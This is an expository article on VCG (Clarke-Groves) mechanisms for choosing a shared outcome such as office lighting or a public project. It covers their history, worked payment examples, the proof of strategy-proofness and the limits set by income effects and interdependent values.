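# VCG mechanisms for choosing one shared outcome for a group

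## The problem of choosing one outcome for a group

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a procedure for making a decision when each person knows how much they care about it and nobody else does. An organiser asks each person what each possible outcome is worth to them, picks the outcome with the largest reported total, and charges payments that ensure nobody can gain from a false answer. The mechanism is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed versions of it between 1961 and 1973. Most people encounter it in auctions, where the outcome is who gets what. It also applies when everyone shares a single outcome, such as whether a town builds a bridge or how bright the lights are in a shared office.

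*smartSDH* (Konstantakopoulos, Hamilton and colleagues, 2020) introduces a lighting experiment in a real office with an example in which two colleagues share a room, and a control system sets the brightness to the average of the two numbers they type in. One types 100%, and the other would like 75%. An honest answer would give 87.5%, so the second colleague types 50% instead, which brings the average to exactly 75%. The second colleague faces no penalty for lying, and the first can't respond by typing a higher number because 100% is the maximum. The room ends up at the second colleague's favourite setting only because of that limit, and anyone who read the two votes afterwards would wrongly conclude that somebody wanted the lights at 50%.

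Majority voting removes this temptation, at least for a yes-or-no question, because a supporter who votes no can only help defeat a project they want. But a vote doesn't show how much anyone cares. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give an example with five people, in which a project is worth 5 to one person and does 1 unit of harm to each of the other four. The project would produce a net gain of 1, but it loses the vote four to one. Everyone would be better off if the project went ahead and the supporter paid each opponent 1.10, which would leave each opponent 0.10 ahead and the supporter 0.60 ahead.

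Asking people to report how much they care as a number, instead of voting, and going ahead if the sum is positive also fails when no money changes hands, because people can gain by exaggerating. An opponent whose honest report of −1 would let the project go through can stop it by reporting −10, and a supporter can answer with 100. If the organiser caps reports at 10 in either direction, everyone's safest report is 10 or −10, and adding up five such reports gives the same decision as majority rule.

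### Public goods and free riding

Economists first met this problem in a different form, where the worry was that people would understate what something was worth to them. A public good is something that one person can enjoy without using it up for others, and that people who have not paid cannot be kept from enjoying, such as clean air, national defence, or a drainage system that serves a whole valley. If a person's bill rises with what they say the good is worth to them, they do best to say that it is worth little and enjoy what the others pay for, which is called free riding. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that no procedure could guarantee the right amount of a public good, because "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) describes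 what happens when a government taxes people in proportion to their reported benefit. Each person understates their benefit, and the group settles on too small an amount because no one can gain by being the first to report more.

Splitting the bill equally doesn't solve this problem. Spiegel's *Clarke-Groves mechanisms for optimal provision of public goods* shows why, using two people who each pay half the cost of a good. In his formula, a person with taste θ gets a value of θG − G²/2 from G units. For example, if the good costs 1 per unit and the two people have tastes of 2 and 1, the best amount for them together is 1 unit. But at half price the first would like 1.5 units and the second 0.5, so the first overstates their taste and the second understates it. Honest reporting is best for both only when their tastes are identical.

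The light in an office is a public good for the people in the room, and since they usually don't pay the electricity bill, they are tempted to exaggerate how much they value it. Whether people overstate or understate their preferences depends on who pays and how. In both cases, the problem is that a person's report changes the outcome for everybody, but what that person pays doesn't reflect how the change affects the others.

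### The model

The rest of the subject rests on a small set of definitions. There are n people, numbered 1 to n, and a finite set X of outcomes that exclude each other, so that exactly one of them happens and everyone lives with it. This is the *shared outcome*. The *value* vᵢ(x) is what outcome x is worth to person i, in money or in points, and it may be negative. The *payment* pᵢ is what person i hands over. A negative payment means that the person receives money. Person i's payoff is then

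uᵢ = vᵢ(x) − pᵢ

Economists call this *quasi-linear utility*. It means that a unit of money is worth the same to a person whatever else happens. Someone who would pay 20 to go from dim to medium light, and 30 to go from medium to bright, must therefore be willing to pay exactly 50 to go from dim to bright. This assumption is restrictive because a person who has just paid 20 is poorer and may be less willing to pay another 30.

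The model also assumes *private values*, meaning that each person knows what the outcomes are worth to them and would not change their valuation if they learned what others know. This is a good assumption for a taste for bright light, but a bad one for people voting on whether to drill for oil, because a neighbour's geological survey should change how much they value drilling.

The *social optimum* is the outcome with the largest sum of values:

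x* = the x in X that maximises v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + vₙ(x)

Adding the same amount to all of one person's values does not change x*, so only the differences between a person's values matter. A social optimum in this sense need not be fair. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine two rich people who would each pay 100 for a project and 99 poor people who would each pay only 1 to stop it. The project would hurt the poor badly, but they offer little because they have little money. The values sum to 101 in favour of the project, so the social optimum is to go ahead.

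Since X can be any finite list, the model also covers auctions, with outcomes such as "Ann gets the painting" and "Ben gets the painting". Milgrom (2012), in *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms*, explains that the analysis Clarke and Groves developed for public projects applies to any choice from a finite set, including Vickrey's case of selling separate items.

A procedure has *decision efficiency* if it picks the social optimum, regardless of the payments. An arrangement has *Pareto efficiency* if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In this model, Pareto efficiency requires both decision efficiency and that no money leaves the group. Suppose that the organiser carries out the project with one supporter at 5 and four opponents at −1, charges the supporter 4, and sends the money out of the group. The VCG mechanism in Osborne and Rubinstein's book produces these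 charges here. The decision is efficient because the values sum to 1. But the supporter is left with 1 and each opponent with −1, a total of −3, whereas the group would have had 0 if it had done nothing. The outcome is not Pareto efficient, because returning the 4 would make people better off at nobody's expense.

The last definition concerns honesty. Write r₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except person i, f for the rule that turns reports into an outcome, and pᵢ for the rule that turns them into i's payment. A procedure is *strategy-proof* if, for every person i, every true vᵢ, every false report rᵢ and every r₋ᵢ,

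vᵢ(f(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)

In words, telling the truth is at least as good as any lie, whatever the others report, even if they lie. The definition doesn't require it to be better than every lie, since many false reports change nothing.

Averaging the brightness votes fails this test, and so does adding up free reports. A majority vote between two options passes but often picks the wrong outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts the result of Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) that, with more than two options and no money, the only strategy-proof procedure in quite general settings is dictatorship, in which one person, named in advance, always gets their favourite. The VCG mechanism avoids this by charging each person according to what the others report the chosen outcome is worth to them, which makes it both strategy-proof and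 decision-efficient when utility is quasi-linear.

### From Vickrey to Tideman and Tullock

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey considered a market with so few buyers and sellers that each could influence the price. He imagined a state agency that handled all trade. It would ask every seller how much they would supply at each price and every buyer how much they would take, then use the answers to work out the efficient trades. For the tenth unit, for example, a seller would receive the price that would have prevailed if that seller had supplied only ten units and everyone else had behaved competitively. A seller's report then determines how much they sell, while the others' reports determine the price of each unit, so nobody gains by misreporting.

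Vickrey found it "highly doubtful" that carrying out his scheme in full could ever be justified, given what public money costs to raise. The agency would pay the sellers more than it collected from the buyers, and the scheme would favour large firms over small ones. So he turned to the sale of a single object, where the same principle needs no subsidy. The highest sealed bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This part of the paper became famous, which probably explains why people think of the whole family of mechanisms as a theory of auctions.

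Clarke's paper, published ten years after Vickrey's, is entirely about public goods, which Vickrey's doesn't cover. At the time, economists generally believed that people would never reveal what a public good was worth to them. In Clarke's scheme, the authorities first assign each person a share of the cost of every unit, and the shares add up to the full cost. Each person then reports how much they would pay for each further unit, and the group buys up to the point where the reported amounts add up to the cost of one more. Each person's bill has two parts. The fixed part is their assigned share of the cost of the amount the group would have chosen if they had accepted that share and reported nothing. The variable part covers the change from that amount to the actual one, and equals the cost of the extra units minus what the others say those units are worth to them. If the person's report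 lowers the amount, the variable part becomes a rebate.

Nobody's report can change their own fixed charge. The variable charge makes each person pay the full cost to the others of moving the decision, so each person moves it exactly as far as is worthwhile to them. Clarke got this result by ignoring income effects, which corresponds to assuming quasi-linear utility in the model above. He also saw that the total payments would usually exceed the cost of the good.

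*Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973) studies the problem within a firm. The head of a large organisation has to make a decision that affects many semi-independent units, and each unit's manager knows things about that unit which the head does not. A manager who cares only about their own unit's profit may send false information to get a better deal. Two ordinary ways of paying managers have drawbacks. A wage for doing the right thing works only if the head already knows what the right thing was. A share in the total profit needs no such knowledge, but it lowers everyone's income when one manager makes a mistake. Groves instead lets each manager keep their unit's profit and adds the profit that the head expects all the other units to make, given the reports, minus a constant. Every manager's income is then the organisation's total profit less a fixed sum, so a manager cannot raise it by misleading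 the head, and may lower it. The organiser can set the constant to any number, which will be important later.

Groves's example in that paper is the division of a scarce resource among enterprises, which isn't strictly a shared outcome, but the head's decision can be of any kind. Clarke and Groves didn't know of each other's work or of Vickrey's. Groves presented an early version at a congress in Cambridge in September 1970, so he and Clarke were working on the problem at about the same time. In 1975 Groves and Martin Loeb published a version for public goods that was equivalent to Clarke's.

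That account of who found what comes from Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*. They say that Clarke's papers had made very little impression on economists, partly because the idea runs against their instincts and partly because of his "difficult writing style". Their own contribution was to present the mechanism as a way for people to vote, on policies or candidates as much as on amounts of a public good. They called it the demand-revealing process. Each voter states what the options are worth to them, the option with the highest total wins, and a voter whose vote changes the result pays the net loss that the change causes the others. They called this payment the "Clarke tax". One of their examples has three voters and three options, with values in dollars:

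| Voter | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 70 |

Majority voting produces a cycle here. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Ranking the outcomes by their totals avoids the cycle because the totals are numbers, and A has the largest.

Tideman and Tullock acknowledged several limits of their process. Voters can still form coalitions to manipulate it. In a large electorate, a single voter rarely changes the result, so few people have a reason to study the question or even to vote. The process does not compensate losers, because doing so would reward them for exaggerating their losses. And a town that can vote on anything can vote to turn one person's house into a park, so Tideman and Tullock expected people who adopted the process to want constitutional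 limits on what could be proposed. Decades later, in *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl counted the pair among the early supporters of Vickrey's ambitions, but judged that experience and Vickrey's own warnings suggested his exact scheme was usually impractical.

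## How the outcome and the payments are computed

Ana, Ben and Cleo share an office whose lights have three settings. An organiser, who could be a colleague or the building's control system, is choosing the setting with the highest total value to the three of them. Their true values, in points, are as follows.

| Person | Dim | Medium | Bright |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 8 |
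| Cleo | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 16 | 14 |

The organiser asks each person to give a value to every setting, adds up the values for each setting, and picks the setting with the largest total. If everyone is honest, that is Medium, with 16, even though it is nobody's favourite. Ben and Cleo both prefer Bright, so it would have won a vote, but its total is only 14 because it is worth nothing to Ana.

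### What each person pays

To compute Ana's payment, the organiser leaves out her numbers and adds up Ben's and Cleo's. Their values total 2 for Dim, 11 for Medium and 14 for Bright, so without Ana the organiser would pick Bright. Her report changes the choice to Medium, which is worth 11 to Ben and Cleo instead of 14, so she pays the difference of 3. Without Ben, the organiser would pick Dim, which is worth 11 to Ana and Cleo. Medium is worth 10 to them, so Ben pays 1. Without Cleo, the organiser would still pick Medium, so she pays nothing.

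| Person | Others' total, Dim | Others' total, Medium | Others' total, Bright | Payment | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2 | 11 | 14 | 14 − 11 = 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Ben | 11 | 10 | 6 | 11 − 10 = 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Cleo | 9 | 11 | 8 | 11 − 11 = 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 |

This is the pivotal mechanism, and Ana and Ben are *pivotal* because their reports change the outcome. Tideman and Tullock described the right it gives people as an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". A person can abstain and accept whatever the others choose at no charge, or change that choice by paying what the change costs the others. A person's own report affects the payment only by changing the outcome, so Ana would pay 3 whether she valued Medium at 5 or at 50.

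The pivotal mechanism belongs to a larger family. Let x* be the outcome with the largest reported total, and let rⱼ(x) be the value that person j reports for outcome x, which equals vⱼ(x) if j is honest. In every VCG mechanism, person i pays

pᵢ = hᵢ(r₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*)

The sum covers everyone except i, and r₋ᵢ again stands for all the reports except i's. The function hᵢ is the *Groves term*. It plays the part of the constant that Groves subtracted from each manager's income, and the designer can choose any function at all, provided that i's own report does not enter into it. The pivotal mechanism uses the largest total that the others could reach without i:

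hᵢ(r₋ᵢ) = the maximum over x in X of Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x)

Since x* is one of the outcomes in X, this maximum is at least as large as the others' total at x*. A pivotal payment is therefore never negative.

The simplest choice is to set the Groves term to zero, so that the organiser pays each person the others' reported value of the chosen outcome. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, analysed this version for a yes-or-no project. In the office example, Ana would receive 11, Ben 10 and Cleo 11. Each would end up with 16, the group's total, and the organiser would pay out 32 points. The pivotal mechanism subtracts 14 from Ana's payment and 11 each from Ben's and Cleo's, which leaves them with payoffs of 2, 5 and 5. Each payoff equals the amount that person adds to the group's total by taking part. The organiser collects 4 points, and cannot simply return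 them to the three without disturbing their incentives.

Osborne and Rubinstein use "VCG mechanism" only for the pivotal version, while Nebel and Mattmüller (2019), in *Game Theory*, use it for the whole family.

### Why an honest report is best

The proof works for any Groves term. Substituting the payment into person i's payoff gives

uᵢ = vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*) − hᵢ(r₋ᵢ)

Person i cannot affect the Groves term, and i's report enters the rest of the formula only by changing x*. So i wants the organiser to choose the x that maximises i's true value plus the others' reported values. The organiser chooses the x that maximises i's *reported* value plus the others' reported values. If i reports truthfully, these are the same thing. In symbols, if a is the outcome when i is honest and b is the outcome after some false report, then

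vᵢ(a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(a) ≥ vᵢ(b) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(b)

because a has the largest such sum of all the outcomes. Subtracting hᵢ(r₋ᵢ) from both sides gives the definition of strategy-proofness. Nebel and Mattmüller sum up the honest person's payoff as social welfare minus a constant.

The argument holds even if the others lie, because it uses their reports as given. It also holds when two outcomes tie for the largest sum of reported values. An honest person gets the same payoff from both, so the organiser can toss a coin.

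The others' reports can also be thought of as setting a price for each outcome. Under the pivotal mechanism, the price of an outcome to Ana is the highest total value the others report for any outcome, minus the total value they report for that one.

| Person | Dim | Medium | Bright |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana: price | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Ana: value minus price | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben: price | 0 | 1 | 5 |
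| Ben: value minus price | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Cleo: price | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Cleo: value minus price | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Medium is everyone's best buy, although the prices differ from person to person. Reporting honestly gets each person their best buy, and lying can only get them another option from the same price list.

For instance, Ana might try to get dim light by reporting 15 for Dim instead of 9. The totals become 17, 16 and 14, and the organiser picks Dim. Ben's and Cleo's reports add up to 2 for Dim and 14 for Bright, so Ana pays the difference, 12. Dim is worth 9 to her, so she ends with −3 instead of 2. Ben could get Bright by raising his report for it from 8 to 11, which brings its total to 17. He would pay 5 and end with 3 instead of 5.

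Understating doesn't help either. If Ana reported 2 for Medium instead of 5 to avoid the payment of 3, Medium's total would fall to 13 and the organiser would pick Bright. Ana would pay nothing, but she would also get nothing from Bright, so she would lose her net gain of 2 from Medium.

Suppose instead that Cleo lies and reports 10 for Bright. The totals are now 11, 16 and 18, so the organiser picks Bright. Ana's prices rise to 16 for Dim and 7 for Medium, both more than she is willing to pay. Her honest report gets her Bright at a price of 0, which is the best she can do given Cleo's false report. The lie lowers the group's true value by 2 points. It also leaves Cleo worse off, since she pays 3 and ends with 3 instead of 5.

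The proof assumes that the others' reports stay fixed while person i decides what to report. Clarke considered what happens if they don't, using two people who report how much they would pay for each quantity of a public good. Suppose one waits for the other's report and then states a value only for the quantity that results. If a person reports nothing for some range of quantities, Clarke's rules assume they value those quantities at exactly their assigned share of the cost. If the other person expects this, they can insist on the quantity that suits them best at their own share, and gain at the expense of the person who waited. Clarke's remedy is for each person to report a full schedule that doesn't depend on the other's report, and the true schedule always meets that requirement. In practice, the organiser can collect sealed reports.

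### A project with a cost

Changing the lights in the example is free, but a bridge or a new roof costs money. Suppose a project costs 30 and three residents, Dora, Emil and Fay, would split the cost equally. Dora values the project at 16, Emil at 9 and Fay at 8.

| Resident | Value | Share of cost | Net value | Others' net total | Tax | Total payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
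| Dora | 16 | 10 | 6 | −3 | 3 | 13 |
| Emil | 9 | 10 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Fay | 8 | 10 | −2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 33 | 30 | 3 | | 3 | 33 |

Emil and Fay would vote against the project because it is worth less to them than their share of the cost. But the three residents' values add up to 33, more than the cost, so the organiser goes ahead. The calculation uses net values, meaning what the project is worth to a resident minus their share. Green and Laffont use the same method to treat a costly project as a costless one. Without Dora, the net total would be −3 and the project would not go ahead, so she pays a tax of 3 on top of her share of 10. Emil and Fay are not pivotal, because the project would still go ahead if either one were left out, so they pay only their shares. Emil ends up 1 worse off, and Fay 2 worse off, than if the residents had done nothing.

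Dora's tax stays at 3 for any reported value above 13. If she reported 12 to save money, the project would fail and she would lose her net gain of 3 points after all payments. Emil could avoid a loss of 1 by claiming the project was worth only 5 to him, which would stop it. He would then owe a tax of 4, the net gain the others would have had from going ahead.

The number of people who pay a tax depends on how close the decision is. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, an opponent is at −5 and four supporters are at 2 each, all net of costs. The total is 3, and it stays positive if any one supporter drops out, so nobody pays a tax even though the opponent loses 5. In another example, the opponent is at −7 and the supporters are at 1, 1, 3 and 4, for a total of 2. This total would turn negative if either the supporter at 3 or the supporter at 4 dropped out, so they pay 1 and 2 respectively.

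*Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* shows that any shares will do, equal or not, if the organiser fixes them in advance and they add up to the whole cost. The shares affect who pays what but not the decision, because the net values always add up to the total value minus the cost. If Dora, Emil and Fay had shares of 15, 8 and 7, each would have a net value of 1, so they would approve the project unanimously and nobody would pay a tax. However, the organiser would need to know their values beforehand to set those shares, and working them out from the reports would again give people a reason to understate their values. Tideman and Tullock add that the organiser must not use a person's reports on earlier projects either, since people would then understate their values today to get a smaller share next time.

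There is another way to bring in the cost, which Green and Laffont mention and Nebel and Mattmüller work through. The organiser counts the government as one more participant, whose value for the project is minus its cost, and assigns no shares. A resident then pays only if the project depends on them, and the payment is the cost minus the others' values. In the example the project depends on all three residents:

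- Dora pays 30 − 17 = 13.
- Emil pays 30 − 24 = 6.
- Fay pays 30 − 25 = 5.

Each of them now gains 3, so none of them loses from the project. But they pay only 24 in total, so the government has to pay the remaining 6.

Both methods lead to the same decision and make truthful reporting each resident's best strategy. They differ in the Groves term because they treat a resident who stays out differently. With fixed shares, that resident counts as valuing the project at exactly their share, so if Emil stayed out, the project would go ahead and he would owe 10. With the government as a participant, the resident counts as valuing the project at zero, so it would fail if Emil stayed out and he would owe nothing.

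Fixed shares can also leave someone owing a tax for a project that is never built, which many people dislike. Suppose that Fay values the project at only 2, so that her net value is −8. The net total is now −3, and the organiser drops the project. Without Fay it would have gone ahead with a net gain of 5 to the others, so she owes a tax of 5. Reporting honestly is still best for her, because she would have lost 8 if the project had gone ahead. Fryxell, in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, argues that nobody should pay if nothing is produced, and proposes a generalisation of the pivotal mechanism that follows this principle. His solution applies to large populations whose government has the power to tax.

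### A good that comes in any quantity

The organiser may have to decide how much of something to provide, such as hours of street lighting or hectares of park. Write G for the quantity and C(G) for its cost. The social optimum is the G that maximises v₁(G) + … + vₙ(G) − C(G). If each extra unit is worth less to people than the one before and costs at least as much to produce, that maximum lies where

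v₁′(G) + v₂′(G) + … + vₙ′(G) = C′(G)

The group should keep buying until everyone's values for one more unit add up to the cost of that unit. Economists call this the *Samuelson condition*, after the 1954 paper in which Samuelson set out his theory of public goods (discussed in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, 2009). The values are added together because everyone uses the same unit. A loaf of bread, which is a private good, goes to one household, so only that household's value counts against the cost of the loaf.

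Spiegel's two-person example satisfies the condition at one unit. A has a taste of 2 and B has a taste of 1, so when G units are provided, the next unit is worth 2 − G to A and 1 − G to B. These marginal values add up to 3 − 2G, which equals the unit cost of 1 when G = 1.

Clarke's two-part bill takes the following form. Write sᵢ for the price per unit that the organiser assigns to person i as their share of the unit cost c. Let G₋ᵢ be the quantity that the group would choose if person i valued every unit at exactly sᵢ, which is the equivalent of staying out. It is the quantity at which the others' marginal values add up to c − sᵢ. Person i then pays

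pᵢ = sᵢG₋ᵢ + ∫ [c − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ′(G)] dG, integrated from G₋ᵢ to G*

The expression in square brackets is the cost of one more unit minus what that unit is worth to everyone else. Tideman and Tullock call it person i's synthetic supply schedule, because it works like a price list, giving the cost to i of each further unit. On a graph, the integral is a rectangle representing the cost of all the units between G₋ᵢ and G*, minus the part of it under the others' combined demand curve, which measures what those units are worth to them. Running the integral backwards gives the rebate for lowering the quantity.

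Working out the integral shows that this is the general VCG payment again, with the cost included:

pᵢ = cG* − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(G*) + hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the largest value the others could get from any quantity after paying their shares c − sᵢ, and they would get it at G₋ᵢ. Since hᵢ doesn't depend on i's report, the proof of strategy-proofness still applies.

In the two-person example, suppose that A and B each have a price of 0.5 per unit. If A stayed out, the group would buy half a unit, so A owes 0.25 for that. A's report raises the quantity to 1. The synthetic supply price for A is 1 − (1 − G) = G, so the extra half unit costs A the area under that line from 0.5 to 1, which is 0.375, and A pays 0.625 in total. If B stayed out, the group would buy 1.5 units and B would owe 0.75. B's report lowers the quantity to 1, which earns B a rebate of 0.125, so B also pays 0.625. Each of them pays half the cost,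 0.5, plus a tax of 0.125, which appears as a small triangle on Tideman and Tullock's graph.

If A and B split the cost, A does best by reporting a taste of 3 to get 1.5 units. With Clarke's payment, A no longer gains from that lie. The table assumes B reports honestly.

| Taste A reports | Quantity | Value to A | A's payoff, splitting the cost | A's payoff, Clarke's payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
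| 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 (true) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.125 | 0.625 |

Clarke explained the difference in terms of average and marginal prices. Under a tax in proportion to reported benefit, a lower report reduces the price of every unit. In his scheme, a person's report changes only how far along the price list they go, and the prices of the earlier units stay the same. He also pointed out that all the participants would pick the same quantity, even though each has a different price list. A's price equals A's marginal value at G = 1. B's price of G − 1 equals B's marginal value of 1 − G at the same quantity.

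*Clarke taxes* (Battiston, 2011) presents a simpler version without fixed prices. Person i pays the cost of the extra units that their report brings about, minus what those units are worth to the others. This gives people no reason to misreport, but the payments may fall far short of the cost. In the two-person example, B alone would buy nothing, so A pays 0.5 for the unit. A alone would buy 1 unit, so B's report changes nothing and B pays nothing. The organiser therefore collects 0.5 for a unit that costs 1. Battiston adds the fixed shares to close this gap.

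The best shares would equal each person's marginal value at the optimum, which is 1 for A and 0 for B in the example. Both triangles would then vanish, and the payments would exactly cover the cost. Economists call this a *Lindahl equilibrium*, after Erik Lindahl. Tideman and Tullock suggested hiring an official to guess the shares and cutting the official's pay by some multiple of the remaining triangles.

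In an example from *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms*, three friends choose how many guests to invite to a party, and guests cost nothing. A party with y guests is worth ay − y²/2 to each friend, where a is the number of guests that friend would like best, which is 20 for Archie, 40 for Betty and 60 for Veronica. The sum of their values is largest at the average, 40 guests. Without Archie, the other two would invite 50. Inviting 40 instead reduces their combined value from 2,500 to 2,400, so Archie pays 100. Without Veronica, the other two would invite 30, and inviting 40 reduces their combined value by 100, so she also pays 100. Betty pays nothing because the other two would invite 40 without her.

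With values of this shape, a person who moves the quantity by d pays (n − 1)d²/2. If 21 people plan the party, seven of each type, each person of Archie's type moves the number of guests by only 1 and pays 10.

The same arithmetic applies to the two colleagues who voted on the brightness of their office. If each person's loss is half the square of the distance from their favourite setting, averaging the two favourites gives the social optimum, so the control system lacked only the payments. The colleague who wants 75% can still get it by voting 50%, but this moves the lights 25 points away from the other's favourite of 100% and incurs a charge of 312.5. An honest vote sets the lights to 87.5%, which gives this colleague a discomfort of 78.1 and a tax of 78.1, together half the charge for voting 50%.

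## Conditions under which the chosen outcome is the social optimum

The outcome with the largest reported total value is guaranteed to be the social optimum only if people report their true values. Truthful reporting is each person's best strategy if utility is quasi-linear and values are private. People must also be able to state a value for every outcome, understand that truthful reporting is in their interest, and act without coordinating their reports. The organiser must ask everyone whom the outcome affects and find the largest total exactly, which is trivial with three options but not with millions of combinations.

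### Income effects and cash limits

Suppose that Ana would pay up to 4 points to have Dim instead of Medium if Medium were free, as her values of 9 and 5 imply. But if she already has to pay 3 for Medium, she feels poorer and would add no more than 2 to get Dim. The others' reports might present her with either of these price lists:

| Price list | Dim | Medium | Bright | Ana's best buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
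| Low | 3 | 0 | 2 | Dim |
| High | 6 | 3 | 0 | Medium |

Dim costs 3 points more than Medium on both lists. If Ana reports that Dim is worth over 3 points more than Medium, she gets Dim on the high list, where she would rather have Medium. If she reports a smaller difference, she gets Medium on the low list, where she would rather have Dim. No single report is best on both lists, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof for her.

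A cash limit is an extreme income effect. In the original example, Ana owes 3 points for Medium. If she has only 2, an honest report leaves her with a debt she can't pay. She does better by lowering her report for Medium from 5 to 2, which reduces Medium's total to 13. The organiser then picks Bright, and the group gets a total value of 14 instead of 16.

Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, worked out how far utility can depart from quasi-linearity before the mechanism fails. They call a person's preferences *parallel* if the extra amount they would pay for one outcome over another doesn't depend on what they are already paying. Ana's preferences above are not parallel, but those of someone with payoff vᵢ(x) − 2pᵢ are, and that person can report the most they would pay for each outcome. Income effects are also harmless when the importance of money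 to a person depends only on how well off they are overall, not on which mix of outcome and payment got them there.

Outside this class, dictatorships can be the only strategy-proof rules that involve no chance, can reach every outcome, never pay anyone, and never leave anyone worse off than getting their least favourite outcome for free. In these dictatorships, one person chooses from a fixed price list. Ma and colleagues proved this for settings with at least three outcomes, where people may have any quasi-linear preferences and all but one of them might also have some preference that is not parallel. Even without the two conditions on payments, only dictatorships remain if a unit of money can be worth slightly more to people under some outcomes than under others.

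The theorem concerns only exact strategy-proofness. If a person's payoff is always within ε of value minus payment, lying can gain them at most 2ε, because the honest and dishonest payoffs can each be off by at most ε. Income effects therefore hardly matter when an office charges its staff a few cents for the lighting, but they matter a lot when a household's share of a new roof is a month's income. Income effects are less of a problem for yes-or-no decisions, because with only two outcomes all preferences count as parallel, as long as people would always rather pay less. Each person then reports the most they would pay to get the option they prefer.

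### One person's information, another person's value

Now suppose the Bright setting uses new lamps, and Ben has tested them and knows whether they flicker. Flicker doesn't bother Ana or Ben, but it gives Cleo headaches. Bright is worth 6 to her if the lamps flicker and 10 if they don't. The social optimum is therefore Medium if they flicker (16 against 14) and Bright if they don't (18 against 16). The lamps do flicker, but Cleo knows only what Ben tells her about them.

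| What Ben tells the others | Cleo's report for Bright | Outcome | Ben's payment | Ben's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lamps flicker (true) | 6 | Medium | 1 | 5 |
| The lamps are fine (false) | 10 | Bright | 1 | 7 |

Ben gains 2 by lying. The proof of strategy-proofness assumes that the others' reports stay fixed whatever Ben says, but here his statement changes Cleo's report. This change lowers his price for Bright from 5 to 1, so his payment depends on what he says.

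No other payment rule would fix this. Ignoring Dim, let d be how much more Ben values Bright than Medium, which only he knows. Moving from Medium to Bright costs the others 4 if the lamps flicker and nothing if they don't. The organiser should therefore pick Bright when d is above 4 if the lamps flicker, and when d is above 0 if they don't. But flicker doesn't affect Ben's own payoff, so he will give whichever report leaves him better off. He therefore faces the same prices in both cases, whereas the right choice requires the extra price for Bright to be 4 if the lamps flicker and 0 if they don't.

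*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) proves a general version. It assumes that people's pieces of information are statistically independent, and it requires only that honesty be best on average when everyone else is honest. Even then, no payment rule gets the optimum chosen if somebody holds information that affects the best choice and other people's values but not their own. The same is true in almost all cases where each person's information has several parts, even if every part affects the person who holds it. The reason is similar to the one in Ben's case. Payments can separate two situations only if they feel different to the person reporting, and the best choice may differ between situations that feel the same to that person.

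An example in Jehiel and Moldovanu's earlier version (1999) shows that the impossibility holds however weakly one person's value depends on another's information. But the size of the loss depends on how strong that dependence is. If flicker took only 0.2 off Cleo's value for Bright, the organiser would choose the wrong option only when d fell within a range 0.2 wide, and the group would lose at most 0.2.

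The optimum may be achievable when each person's information is a single number. *Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with two people and three projects: a bridge, a library and a train station. Each person i has a private number sᵢ and values the projects as follows.

| Project | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 | Total when s₂ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
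| Bridge | 3s₂ | s₂ | 4 |
| Library | s₁/2 + s₂ | s₁ + s₂/2 | 1.5s₁ + 1.5 |
| Station | 2s₁ | 0 | 2s₁ |

When s₂ = 1, the bridge is the social optimum for s₁ up to 5/3, the library for s₁ between 5/3 and 3, and the station above 3. As s₁ rises, person 1's value grows slowest for the bridge and fastest for the station, so prices can lead person 1 to choose the optimal project. Charging person 1 7/6 for the bridge, nothing for the library and 7/2 for the station achieves this. At s₁ = 2, person 1 would be left with 1.83 from the bridge, 2 from the library and 0.5 from the station, and so chooses the library, which is the social optimum.

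Cohen and colleagues show that, when values rise linearly with a person's own number, a truthful mechanism can choose the optimum if and only if these two orderings agree. Even then, honesty is a person's best strategy only if the others are honest too. Where the orderings disagree, the guarantees are weaker for shared outcomes than for auctions. In one case with m projects and fairly simple values, no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 1/m of the best total, which picking a project at random also achieves. For projects like swimming pools and libraries, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a quarter of the best total, because their mechanism can exclude some people in advance. This doesn't work for the lights in a shared room, because an organiser can't exclude anyone there from the light.

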